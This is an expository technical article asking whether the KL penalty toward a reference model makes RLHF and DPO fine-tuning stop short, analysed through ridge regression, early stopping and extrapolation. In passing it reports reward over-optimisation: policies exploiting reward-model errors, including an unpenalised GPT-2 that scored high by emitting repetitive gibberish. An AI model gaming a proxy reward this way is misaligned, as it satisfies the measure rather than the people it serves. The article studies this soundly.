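# Does the KL Penalty Toward the Reference Model Make Preference Fine-Tuning Stop Short?

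## How preference fine-tuning uses a reference model

Preference fine-tuning adjusts a language model toward the responses people prefer. It comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Developers collect judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better, then train the model to make the better kind more likely. In most versions of the method, they also keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, called the reference model, and penalise the model being trained for moving away from it. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence multiplied by a coefficient, β. Researchers disagree about whether this penalty leaves the finished model short of where it ought to be.

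### From example answers to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using the usual sequence of steps. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to get the supervised checkpoint. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and each ranking gives pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model produced answers to 31,000 prompts, a second network scored them, and training shifted probability toward the answers that scored well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

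People disagree about such pairs. InstructGPT's own labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so it makes sense to treat each choice as a matter of probability. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that people pick y₁ over y₂ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

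where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two responses and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters: adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing.

A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers usually take the supervised checkpoint, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the resulting network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. This means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one.

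The result is a proxy reward, meant to measure the true reward. Because human judgements are expensive, experimenters use a substitute for the true reward too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard, labelled 100,000 pairs with it, and trained other reward models on those labels. They could then track both the proxy and gold scores during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same setup and adds a check in which GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplies the feedback.

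### The penalty and the policy it favours

Call the model in training the policy, π, and think of it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Its KL divergence from the reference is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The logarithm in this sum is the log-ratio of a response, and the divergence is the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the reference gives each of them 50%. A policy that gives A 80% and B 20% has a divergence of 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. A policy identical to the reference has a divergence of zero. If the reference had given A only 1%, the same 80/20 policy would have a divergence of 3.19, more than sixteen times as high. The penalty is therefore largest when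 the policy moves probability to responses the reference hardly ever produces.

Real responses run to hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words), and nobody can sum over all possible sequences. Training code therefore estimates the divergence from sampled responses. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the details of that estimate can decide whether a run is stable, but the intended objective is the same throughout:

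$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This problem has an exact solution. Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, divides the objective by −β and rearranges it. What remains is itself a KL divergence, between π and the distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

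plus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so π* is the best policy. To find it, take the reference probability of each response, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and divide by Z(x), the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

In the two-response example, let A have a reward 1 higher than B. The optimal policy then gives A these probabilities:

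| β | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

The right-hand column shows that at β = 1 the optimal policy still answers B about 97% of the time, because the reference model usually does, even though people prefer A in 73% of comparisons. At β = 0.1 the reference model has almost no effect. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward changes π* in the same way as halving β.

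### DPO: the same optimum without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which works without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu et al., 2026) calls DPO the de facto standard for training on a fixed set of preference pairs. Deriving DPO takes two steps.

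Start from the formula for π*, take logarithms, and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

This reading of the formula gives a reward function for any policy. The implicit reward of a response is β times its log-ratio, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

Now put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. That model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the awkward term log Z(x) cancels, and the probability of the human choice depends on nothing except the policy and the reference. The result is shortest to write with margins. A model's margin m on a pair is its log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and the difference between the two implicit rewards works out as β times the gap between the policy's margin and the reference's. Replacing π* with the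 policy in training, and maximising the probability of the recorded choices, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_{\pi} - m_{\text{ref}})\big)\big].$$

The loss falls as the policy's margin grows beyond the reference's. It has no KL term, but β still controls how far the policy moves from the reference. The modeled probability of a preference reaches 73% when the policy's margin exceeds the reference's by 1/β, which is 1 at β = 1 and 20 at β = 0.05.

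### Why developers introduced the penalty

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to GPT-2 and ran one test without it. The task was to continue passages from novels in a positive mood, and the reward came from a classifier they had trained on Amazon reviews. The unpenalised policy reached an average score equivalent to 99.97% positive, but it produced continuations such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Adding a bonus for varied output still resulted in gibberish. One purpose of the penalty was therefore to keep the text fluent. When the researchers had people judge continuations in the mood task, they asked only about style and relied on the KL term to preserve coherence and topic.

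The penalty is also meant to preserve abilities that the preference data do not exercise. Lambert's chapter reports that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that how much performance a model loses on earlier tasks closely tracks its KL divergence from the starting model (R² = 0.96). In InstructGPT, scores on public language benchmarks dropped despite the penalty, so the team mixed ordinary pretraining text back into the training to restore them.

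Another reason for the penalty is that the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of response, so its scores for other kinds are less trustworthy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, used the KL term to keep the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, and to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also justifies the penalty by the risk that a policy will exploit the reward model's errors. Past some point, the proxy reward can keep rising while the true reward falls, which is called over-optimisation.

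Ziegler and colleagues varied β during some runs to hold the divergence at a chosen target. Developers have since gone back to a small fixed β or, in some fields, dropped the penalty. According to Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, recent recipes for tool-using agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty. Many recipes without the penalty use tasks where a program can check the answer, which provides a reward that is harder to exploit than a learned one. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that most RLHF methods still include the penalty.

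### Where training stops

Early stopping also limits training, alongside the penalty. It means ending training, or picking a checkpoint, before the objective has reached its maximum. Sometimes the run is simply short, as in *REBEL* (2024), which trained its DPO baseline for one pass over the summarisation data at β = 0.05. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) trained for eight passes with the same β, then chose the checkpoint with the best mix of win rate and quality on manual inspection.

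Such runs may not reach π*. In the mood task, Ziegler and colleagues knew the reward function exactly, so they could estimate the optimal policy's reward at each value of the divergence. After 2 million sampled continuations, the length of their main experiments, the trained policies got clearly less reward than the optimal policy at the same divergence from the reference. Longer training closed most of the gap. A policy with this shortfall may need to change in a different way more than it needs to move further from the reference.

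The KL penalty and early stopping may have much the same effect. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's coefficient, β, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A larger penalty made the gold reward settle earlier, an effect they called "akin to early stopping", though they warned that the result could be sensitive to their training settings.

### The yardsticks

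Experiments on preference fine-tuning often use three benchmarks, all with a language model as the judge. One of them, AlpacaEval, has 805 instructions. In version 2.0, the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Answer length affects the raw win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the baseline model to be concise or detailed, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length difference to zero to get a length-controlled win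 rate. With this correction, the same prompts produced win rates between only 41.9% and 51.6%, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Open-source models that had been through RLHF fell furthest in the ranking. A higher raw win rate after preference training may therefore reflect longer answers.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts drawn from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries. A judge model compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4 twice, swapping the order the second time. MT-Bench is older and smaller, with 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and GPT-4 usually grades each answer out of ten. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which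 introduced MT-Bench, found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges over 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

MT-Bench is poor at telling similar models apart, so small gains on it deserve little weight. Li and colleagues compared 20 leading models and found that confidence intervals did not overlap for 22.6% of pairs on MT-Bench, compared with 83.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 87.4% on Arena-Hard.

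DPO does not train a separate proxy reward model, so studies of over-optimisation in DPO also use judges of this kind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4 win rates in place of the true reward.

### Why models might stop short

The formula for π* gives one reason to suspect that the KL penalty makes fine-tuning stop short. If the reference strongly favours a worse answer and β is not small, the optimal policy keeps giving that answer even when the reward is entirely right. Early stopping can add to the shortfall. Ridge regression similarly pulls its estimates toward zero by design, and anyone who knows roughly how strong such a pull is may be tempted to reverse it.

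Some experiments suggest that moving a trained model further from its reference can improve it. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) describes a method that starts from the weights of an aligned model and moves them further in the direction they took from the supervised checkpoint. This improved many open-source models without any further training. Yuan and colleagues find that when the reference gives the rejected response in a pair the higher probability, DPO's training signal can fade while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly.

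Developers added the KL penalty because a policy can pass the best point for the true reward while its proxy reward is still rising. A policy that stops short of the highest proxy reward may therefore already be at that point or past it. A claim that a model undershoots needs a stated measure of quality that would rank the model below another policy further from the reference in the same direction. The remaining questions are whether aligned models undershoot by measures that follow the true reward, and whether the KL penalty and early stopping are the cause when they do.

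## What ridge regression and early stopping say about undoing shrinkage

Shrinkage pulls an estimate toward a fixed point, which adds bias and reduces variance. For linear regression, statisticians have worked out how much shrinkage is best, so they can also tell when to stretch a shrunken estimate back out. This section uses zero as the fixed point, but the results are the same for any other point because we can measure the coefficients relative to it.

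### One coefficient

Suppose a coefficient has the true value θ, and the data give an unbiased estimate of it (one that is right on average) with variance v. Now keep only a fraction c of that estimate. The average result is cθ, which falls short of the truth by (1 − c)θ, and the variance drops from v to c²v. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

$$\text{error}(c) = (1-c)^2\theta^2 + c^2 v.$$

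Setting the derivative to zero gives the best fraction,

$$c^* = \frac{\theta^2}{\theta^2 + v}.$$

The best fraction is below 1 whenever there is any noise, so a little shrinkage always beats none, and the best estimate is biased. With θ = 2 and v = 1, the best fraction is 0.8. The estimate averages 1.6 when the true value is 2, and its error is 0.80. Removing the bias by setting c = 1 raises the error to 1.00.

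Suppose instead that someone has shrunk the estimate too much, to c = 0.5, where its error is 1.25. Multiplying the estimate by 1.6 raises c to 0.8 and reduces the error to 0.80. In terms of the extrapolation factor λ, the starting point is λ = 0, the shrunk estimate is λ = 1, and the multiplied estimate is λ = 1.6.

If the data are noisier, with v = 9, the best fraction falls to 0.31. At c = 0.5 the error is 3.25, and the same stretch raises it to 5.92. More shrinkage would reduce the error, even though the estimate already averages only half the true value.

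The bias at c = 0.5 is the same in both cases, because the estimate averages 1 and the true coefficient is 2. Knowing how much a procedure shrinks its estimates is therefore not enough to justify stretching them. One also needs to know how large the true coefficient is compared with the noise.

The error is a parabola in c with its lowest point at c*, so a stretch helps if it ends closer to c* than it began. When c* is 0.8 and the estimate starts at 0.5, any endpoint between 0.5 and 1.1 is an improvement, which corresponds to any λ between 1 and 2.2. A wide range of λ will therefore improve an estimate that is well short of the optimum. An improvement at some λ shows that the original estimate was too short, but not that the new one is about right.

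### Many directions

A regression with many coefficients splits into problems like this one. Let X be the matrix of inputs for n examples with p features each. The eigenvectors of XᵀX/n are perpendicular directions in the space of coefficients, and least squares can estimate the coefficient along each direction separately. The eigenvalue s of a direction measures how much the inputs vary along it. Let κ be the noise variance divided by n. The least-squares estimate along a direction then has variance κ/s, so estimates along weak directions (those with small s) are noisy.

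Ridge regression minimises the average squared error on the data plus μ times the squared size of the coefficients. Along each direction, the solution keeps a fraction s/(s + μ) of the least-squares estimate.

Early stopping gets a similar result with no penalty. Gradient descent starts from zero and takes repeated steps that reduce the error on the data. If the steps are infinitesimally small, which makes the process a gradient flow, the coefficient along each direction closes its gap to the least-squares value at a rate proportional to s. After time t it has covered a fraction 1 − exp(−ts) of the distance. With μ = 0.1 and t = 10, the two methods compare as follows:

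| Eigenvalue s | Ridge keeps | Gradient flow keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.99995 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.632 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

Ridge regression and early stopping both shrink the weak directions most. By the time gradient flow stops, it has almost completely fitted the strong direction, while ridge still shrinks that direction by 9%.

The table matches the two methods by setting t = 1/μ, as Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019) did in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*. They showed that stopping at time t gives exactly the solution of a ridge-like problem in which each direction has its own penalty, s/(exp(ts) − 1). At t = 10, that penalty is 0.095 when s is 0.01, 0.058 when s is 0.1, and nearly zero when s is 1.

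Ali and colleagues also proved that the coefficient error of gradient flow at time t is at most 1.69 times that of ridge at μ = 1/t. At these matched settings, gradient flow keeps at least as much of each direction as ridge does, so its bias is no larger. It keeps at most 1.2985 times as much, so its variance is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as large. The bound holds at every stopping time, for any inputs and any true coefficients, as long as the noise is uncorrelated and has the same variance for every example. For predictions on new inputs, they proved the bound only on average over a distribution of true coefficients that favours no direction.

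The two methods are even closer when each uses its best setting. Averaged over coefficients of that kind, gradient flow's lowest error is between 1 and 1.2147 times ridge's. *Accelerated Gradient Flow* (Sheng and Ali, 2022) lowers the upper limit to 1.0786 by letting the stopping time differ from 1/μ. In a simulation by Ali and colleagues with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the ratio was 1.0036.

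In the same simulation, they also matched the methods by the length of the coefficient vector, which is how far each had moved from zero. The errors then differed by at most 0.5% along the whole path. This resembles Gao and colleagues' result for the KL penalty, where only the distance moved mattered.

### Why one ridge penalty can be best everywhere

The lower limit of 1 in these comparisons means that early stopping cannot beat the best ridge penalty on average. The one-coefficient formula explains why. Put the variance κ/s into it, and the best fraction to keep becomes

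$$c^* = \frac{\theta^2}{\theta^2 + \kappa/s} = \frac{s}{s + \kappa/\theta^2}.$$

This is the ridge fraction with a penalty of κ/θ². If the squared coefficients have the same average size in every direction, the single penalty μ* = κ/θ² keeps the best fraction in all of them.

Suppose two directions have eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, the true coefficient is 2 in each, and κ = 0.1. The variances are then 0.1 and 1, so the weak direction has the same coefficient and variance as the first example. The best penalty is 0.025, which keeps 97.6% of the coefficient in the strong direction and 80% in the weak one.

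Gradient flow reaches the best fraction in a given direction at time ln(1 + s/μ*)/s. This time is 3.7 for the strong direction and 16.1 for the weak one, so any single stopping time is a compromise. The compromise does little harm, because the strong direction has so little noise that it barely needs shrinking.

### Stopping early on top of a penalty

Preference fine-tuning often combines a penalty with early stopping, and regression gives a clear answer about that combination. Gradient flow on the ridge objective has kept, by time t, the fraction

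$$\frac{s}{s+\mu}\Big(1 - e^{-t(s+\mu)}\Big).$$

This fraction rises from zero toward the ridge fraction and never passes it. If μ is at or above μ*, the ridge fraction is no larger than the best one, so stopping early only shrinks the estimate further. If μ is below μ*, the fraction passes the best one on its way up, and stopping near that point helps.

Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, proved this for gradient descent with steps of finite size and a wide range of step-size schedules. Like the argument above, their theorem holds on average over true coefficients that favour no direction. They credit Stark and Steinerberger with concurrently proving, for constant step sizes, that early stopping does not help above the threshold.

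In one of their simulations, with 40 examples and 100 features, the best penalty was 0.306. Early stopping helped at penalties of 0 and 0.061, but not at 0.306 or 0.49. They then used the pixels of 1,000 images of handwritten digits as inputs, simulated the coefficients and the noise, and tried six step-size schedules. With no penalty, early stopping helped under every schedule except one, whose steps shrank so fast that training nearly stopped on its own. At half the best penalty, early stopping helped less, and at one and a half times the best penalty, the error kept falling until the end of training. Colour photographs gave the same pattern.

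Sonthalia and colleagues also suggest that stopping early with a penalty below μ* might do better than running to convergence at μ*. It might for a particular set of true coefficients, but it cannot on average over the coefficients their theorem assumes, because ridge at μ* already keeps the best fraction in every direction.

Using both restraints can therefore leave an estimate short even if each was chosen sensibly. In the two-direction example, ridge at the best penalty of 0.025 keeps 0.8 of the weak direction. If training with that penalty stops at t = 10, it keeps only 0.57, and the error in that direction rises from 0.80 to 1.06. Stretching the estimate or training for longer would help.

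### Stretching everything by the same factor

The simplest way to undo shrinkage is to multiply the whole estimate by one number. This works badly when the shrinkage was uneven.

In the example with two directions, a ridge penalty of 0.1 is four times the best value. It keeps 0.909 of the strong direction and 0.5 of the weak one, and the total error is 1.37, nearly all of it from the weak direction. Stretching both by 1.6 brings the weak direction to its best value, 0.8. But it also takes the strong direction to 1.45, well past the truth, and raises that direction's error from 0.12 to 1.04. The total error rises to 1.84.

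A smaller stretch does help. The best common factor, about 1.22, lowers the total error to 1.15, but that is still well above the 0.90 achieved by the best ridge penalty. If the aim is accurate prediction instead of accurate coefficients, the best common factor falls to 1.09, because the inputs vary more along the strong directions and errors there count for more. In both cases the best common factor leaves the weak directions too short, because a larger one would overstretch the strong directions, which had little shrinkage to undo.

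### Richardson extrapolation

A second fit with a different penalty makes a better correction possible. Richardson extrapolation is an old technique from numerical analysis for removing an error that grows in proportion to some setting. Bach (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Richardson Extrapolation in Machine Learning*, applied it to ridge regression. Let w(μ) be the ridge solution with penalty μ. For a small penalty, w(μ) differs from the unpenalised solution by roughly μ times some fixed vector, and w(2μ) differs by twice that. The combination

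$$2w(\mu) - w(2\mu)$$

cancels the difference, leaving an error of order μ².

It also equals w(μ) plus the step from w(2μ) to w(μ). It is therefore an extrapolation to λ = 2 on the line through two fitted models, with the more heavily penalised one at λ = 0. The common stretch puts the starting point at λ = 0 instead. This difference matters because doubling the penalty hardly changes the weights along the strong directions, so the step between the two fits is mostly along directions that the penalty was holding back.

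Along a direction with eigenvalue s, the extrapolated estimate falls short of least squares by a fraction

$$\frac{2\mu^2}{(s+\mu)(s+2\mu)}.$$

This is always positive, so the correction never overshoots the least-squares estimate. With μ = 0.1, the fraction kept rises from 0.909 to 0.985 in the strong direction and from 0.5 to 0.667 in the weak one.

The table compares the corrections on the two-direction example, first with the original noise (κ = 0.1) and then with nine times as much (κ = 0.9):

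| Estimate | Keeps at s = 1 | Keeps at s = 0.1 | Error, κ = 0.1 | Error, κ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, μ = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 1.37 | 4.03 |
| Ridge stretched by 1.6 | 1.45 | 0.80 | 1.84 | 8.65 |
| Richardson, from μ = 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 5.32 |
| Least squares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 9.90 |

When there is little noise, Richardson extrapolation removes most of the excess error by reducing the bias from shrinkage. With more noise, it makes the estimate worse. The best penalty is then 0.225, so ridge at 0.1 already shrinks too little, and extrapolation reduces the shrinkage further.

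Bach proved that the damage is limited to 4 times the squared bias and 5 times the variance of ridge at the same penalty. These bounds are loose, because the formula for the shortfall implies that the squared bias never increases and the variance grows by a factor of at most 2.25.

Extrapolation has less of an advantage over ridge when ridge uses its own best penalty. In the low-noise column, ridge at 0.025 has an error of 0.90, which beats Richardson's 0.99. Richardson's improvement from 1.37 came from correcting for a badly chosen penalty, and choosing a better one would also have lowered the error. Bach found that extrapolation makes the error fall faster with more data only when the signal is smooth, meaning that the true coefficients are concentrated heavily in the strong directions. For such signals, ridge's squared bias cannot shrink faster than μ², and extrapolation moves that limit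 to μ⁴. For rougher signals, well-tuned ridge already achieves the best possible rate. In an experiment with 200 noisy observations of a smooth function, Bach let every method use its best penalty, and extrapolation still gave the lower error.

### Negative penalties

The ridge formula also works with a negative penalty μ. The fraction s/(s + μ) then exceeds 1, so the solution is longer than the least-squares estimate. Kim and Oh (2025), in *A Ridge Too Far*, call this anti-shrinkage. It is strongest in directions with small eigenvalues. μ must be greater than minus the smallest eigenvalue, since otherwise the objective has no minimum.

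A negative penalty does very badly in the two-direction example. A penalty of −0.05 multiplies the least-squares estimate by 1.05 in the strong direction and by 2.0 in the weak one, and even with little noise the error is 8.12. The formula for c* explains this, because least squares is unbiased here and the best fraction of an unbiased estimate to keep is never above 1. Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, proved that the best penalty for prediction is never negative when there are fewer features than examples. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, proved the same under weaker assumptions, provided that the training and test data come from the same distribution.

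When there are more features than examples, a negative penalty can work best. The data then cover only some directions, and the usual fit sets the coefficients along the rest to zero, so the estimate is biased even when μ = 0. Patil and colleagues describe this effect as a penalty that arises from the data. A negative μ subtracts from that penalty but increases variance.

Having many features is not enough to make the best penalty negative. Wu and Xu found that noise must also be low and the signal must lie mainly in the directions where the inputs vary most. If the signal lies mainly in the directions where they vary least, the best penalty is positive even with no noise. If it favours no direction, the best penalty is positive whenever there is noise. Enough noise makes the best penalty positive in every case, although the amount needed grows with the number of features per example. Patil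 and colleagues relaxed the condition on the signal. In one of their simulations, half the signal lay along the strongest direction and half along the weakest, and the best penalty was still negative when noise was low.

Kim and Oh conclude that a negative adjustment helps when the signal lies in weak directions. This seems to contradict Wu and Xu, but Wu and Xu ask about the sign of the total penalty, while Kim and Oh ask whether to reduce a penalty that is already positive. The total may well stay above zero after their adjustment. A conservative penalty does the most harm in the weak directions, so if much of the signal is there, reducing the penalty helps as long as the added variance is smaller than the bias removed.

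A negative penalty can also be best when the test data differ from the training data, even with plenty of examples. Patil and colleagues found this in a simulation with twice as many examples as features, where the true coefficients at test time were double those in training. A single coefficient shows why. If the target is 2θ instead of θ, the best fraction to keep doubles to 2θ²/(θ² + v), which is 1.6 when θ = 2 and v = 1. They saw a similar shift on real images, in a regression that predicted the value of a handwritten digit. When the test set contained every digit, the best penalty was 1.03. As they removed the 4s, then the 3s, then the 2s from the test set, it fell to 0.48, 0.00 and −0.48.

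In this last case, unlike the others, the estimate may have been exactly right for the training problem. Going further helps because a stronger version of what the training data contained scores higher on the test. Someone who saw only the improvement could easily mistake it for evidence of excess shrinkage.

### Deciding whether to undo it

Even the best amount of shrinkage biases an estimate whenever the true coefficient is not zero. Undoing shrinkage helps only where the total pull, including any from early stopping or from having too few examples, exceeded the optimum for the quantity being measured. Calculating that optimum requires the ratio of signal to noise, which people rarely know. Sonthalia and colleagues, for example, need an estimate of it to calculate the best stopping time. The usual alternative is to try several values of μ, t or λ and compare the errors on held-out data.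 This is easy in regression because the held-out examples include the true outcomes, with their noise. Held-out comparisons scored by a proxy reward would not provide the same check.

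## In what sense the KL penalty shrinks a policy

For small changes to the policy, the KL penalty has the same form as a ridge penalty. The two differ more as the policy moves further from the reference model, mainly because a regression still has a least-squares solution without the penalty, while reward maximisation usually has no equivalent.

### Small changes to the policy

Let d be the list of changes that training has made to the model's weights. The divergence from the reference is zero when d is zero and can never be negative, so it has no linear term there, and the leading term is quadratic:

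$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} F d.$$

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the reference model's output probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. Multiplied by β, the expression is a ridge penalty centred on the reference. Ordinary ridge penalizes steps of the same length equally in every direction, whereas this penalty is close to zero for a change that barely alters the output. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref‖π), also has the Fisher matrix as its curvature. Near the reference, it therefore makes little difference which divergence the penalty uses.

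With only two responses, A and B, one number, the log-odds of A, describes the policy. If the reference gives A probability p, the divergence is approximately ½p(1 − p) times the squared change in the log-odds. For a move from 50% to 55%, the exact and approximate divergences are both 0.0050. The approximation is worse for the larger moves worked out earlier. It gives 0.240 for going from 50% to 80%, where the exact value is 0.193, and 0.18 for going from 1% to 80%, where the exact value is 3.19. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026), which uses the quadratic form to limit how much an intervention disturbs a model's next-token probabilities, also notes that the approximation can be larger or smaller than the exact divergence.

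The quadratic form explains one regularity in RLHF training. A small change in the policy alters the expected reward in proportion to d and the divergence in proportion to d², so the gain in reward should grow with the square root of the divergence. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports roughly this relation and explains it the same way.

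The resemblance to ridge regression begins to fail in how the solution responds to a weaker penalty. If the expected reward rises linearly with slope g, the best change is d = F⁻¹g/β, so halving β doubles it. In ridge regression, halving the penalty never doubles a coefficient, because the squared error, unlike a linear reward, is curved and rises again beyond the least-squares estimate.

The analogy with ridge regression holds again when the reward has a maximum at a finite target. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) solves the case where the reference is a mixture of Gaussian distributions and the reward is minus the squared distance from a target. Suppose the policy outputs one number, the reference is a single Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is 10. The best policy's mean covers a fraction 1/(1 + β/2) of the distance from the reference mean to the target, which has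 the same form as the ridge fraction s/(s + μ). The mean is 5 at β = 2 and 9.1 at β = 0.2, and it never passes 10. The variance falls from 0.5 to 0.09 between those two values of β and goes to zero as β does, so even here the policy converges to a single answer.

### The reference as a prior

Ridge regression has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose a statistician believes, before seeing any data, that the coefficients follow a Gaussian distribution centered on zero. Combining this prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, and the ridge estimate is its peak. The right penalty is then the ratio of noise to signal.

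Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the KL penalty in the same way in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy π* is the posterior. The penalty's strength controls the size of the update, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes training with no penalty as an infinite update.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to separate choosing a target distribution from getting the model to approximate it. The KL penalty helps determine the target, π*, whereas early stopping interferes with the approximation by leaving the policy somewhere between the reference and π*. Even if π* is a poor target, more training on the same objective will not move a policy that has reached it.

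The Bayesian reading does not justify the size of the pull toward the reference, however. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little guidance on hyperparameters such as β. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood, and it is not the probability of any observed data. More data also has a different effect than in regression, where the best penalty shrinks as the number of examples grows. In fine-tuning, more comparisons make the estimated reward more accurate but not larger, so at a fixed β the reference pulls as hard after a million comparisons as after a thousand.

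The reference model also differs in kind from a statistician's prior, which is a guess about the coefficients that the data help to estimate. If the reference model gives one answer a probability of 80% and another 20%, the 80% is not an estimate of how many people prefer the first. The model may favour an answer because it is short or uses common phrasing. Averaging a poor guess with evidence can still reduce error, as the regression results showed, but those results depended on what the prior implied about the quantity being estimated.

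Critics of the Bayesian reading object to treating the original distribution as something to preserve. They argue that if a question has a best answer, the model should give it every time, and that developers who want variety should include it in the reward. On this view, the penalty is a practical device that keeps the policy exploring and prevents it from changing too quickly for the reward model to remain accurate. Korbak and colleagues concede that in translation or summarisation one may care only about the single best output. They reply that a full distribution still lets the developer measure the model's uncertainty, and that a model's most likely output is often poor. The disagreement is partly about what language models are for, so it cannot be resolved mathematically.

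### What is left when the penalty is gone

The expected reward is the average of the rewards of all responses, weighted by the policy's probabilities. A weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the largest value, so if a single response has the highest reward, the best unpenalised policy gives that response every time. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration.

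The approach to this endpoint is steady and fast. From the formula for π*,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}.$$

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, training multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by 2.7 at β = 1, by about 22,000 at β = 0.1, and by a number with 44 digits at β = 0.01. Each halving of β doubles the gap between the log-ratios of the two responses, without limit. Removing all the shrinkage from a regression leaves the answer the data alone would give, whereas removing it all from a policy leaves one that always gives the same response to a given prompt.

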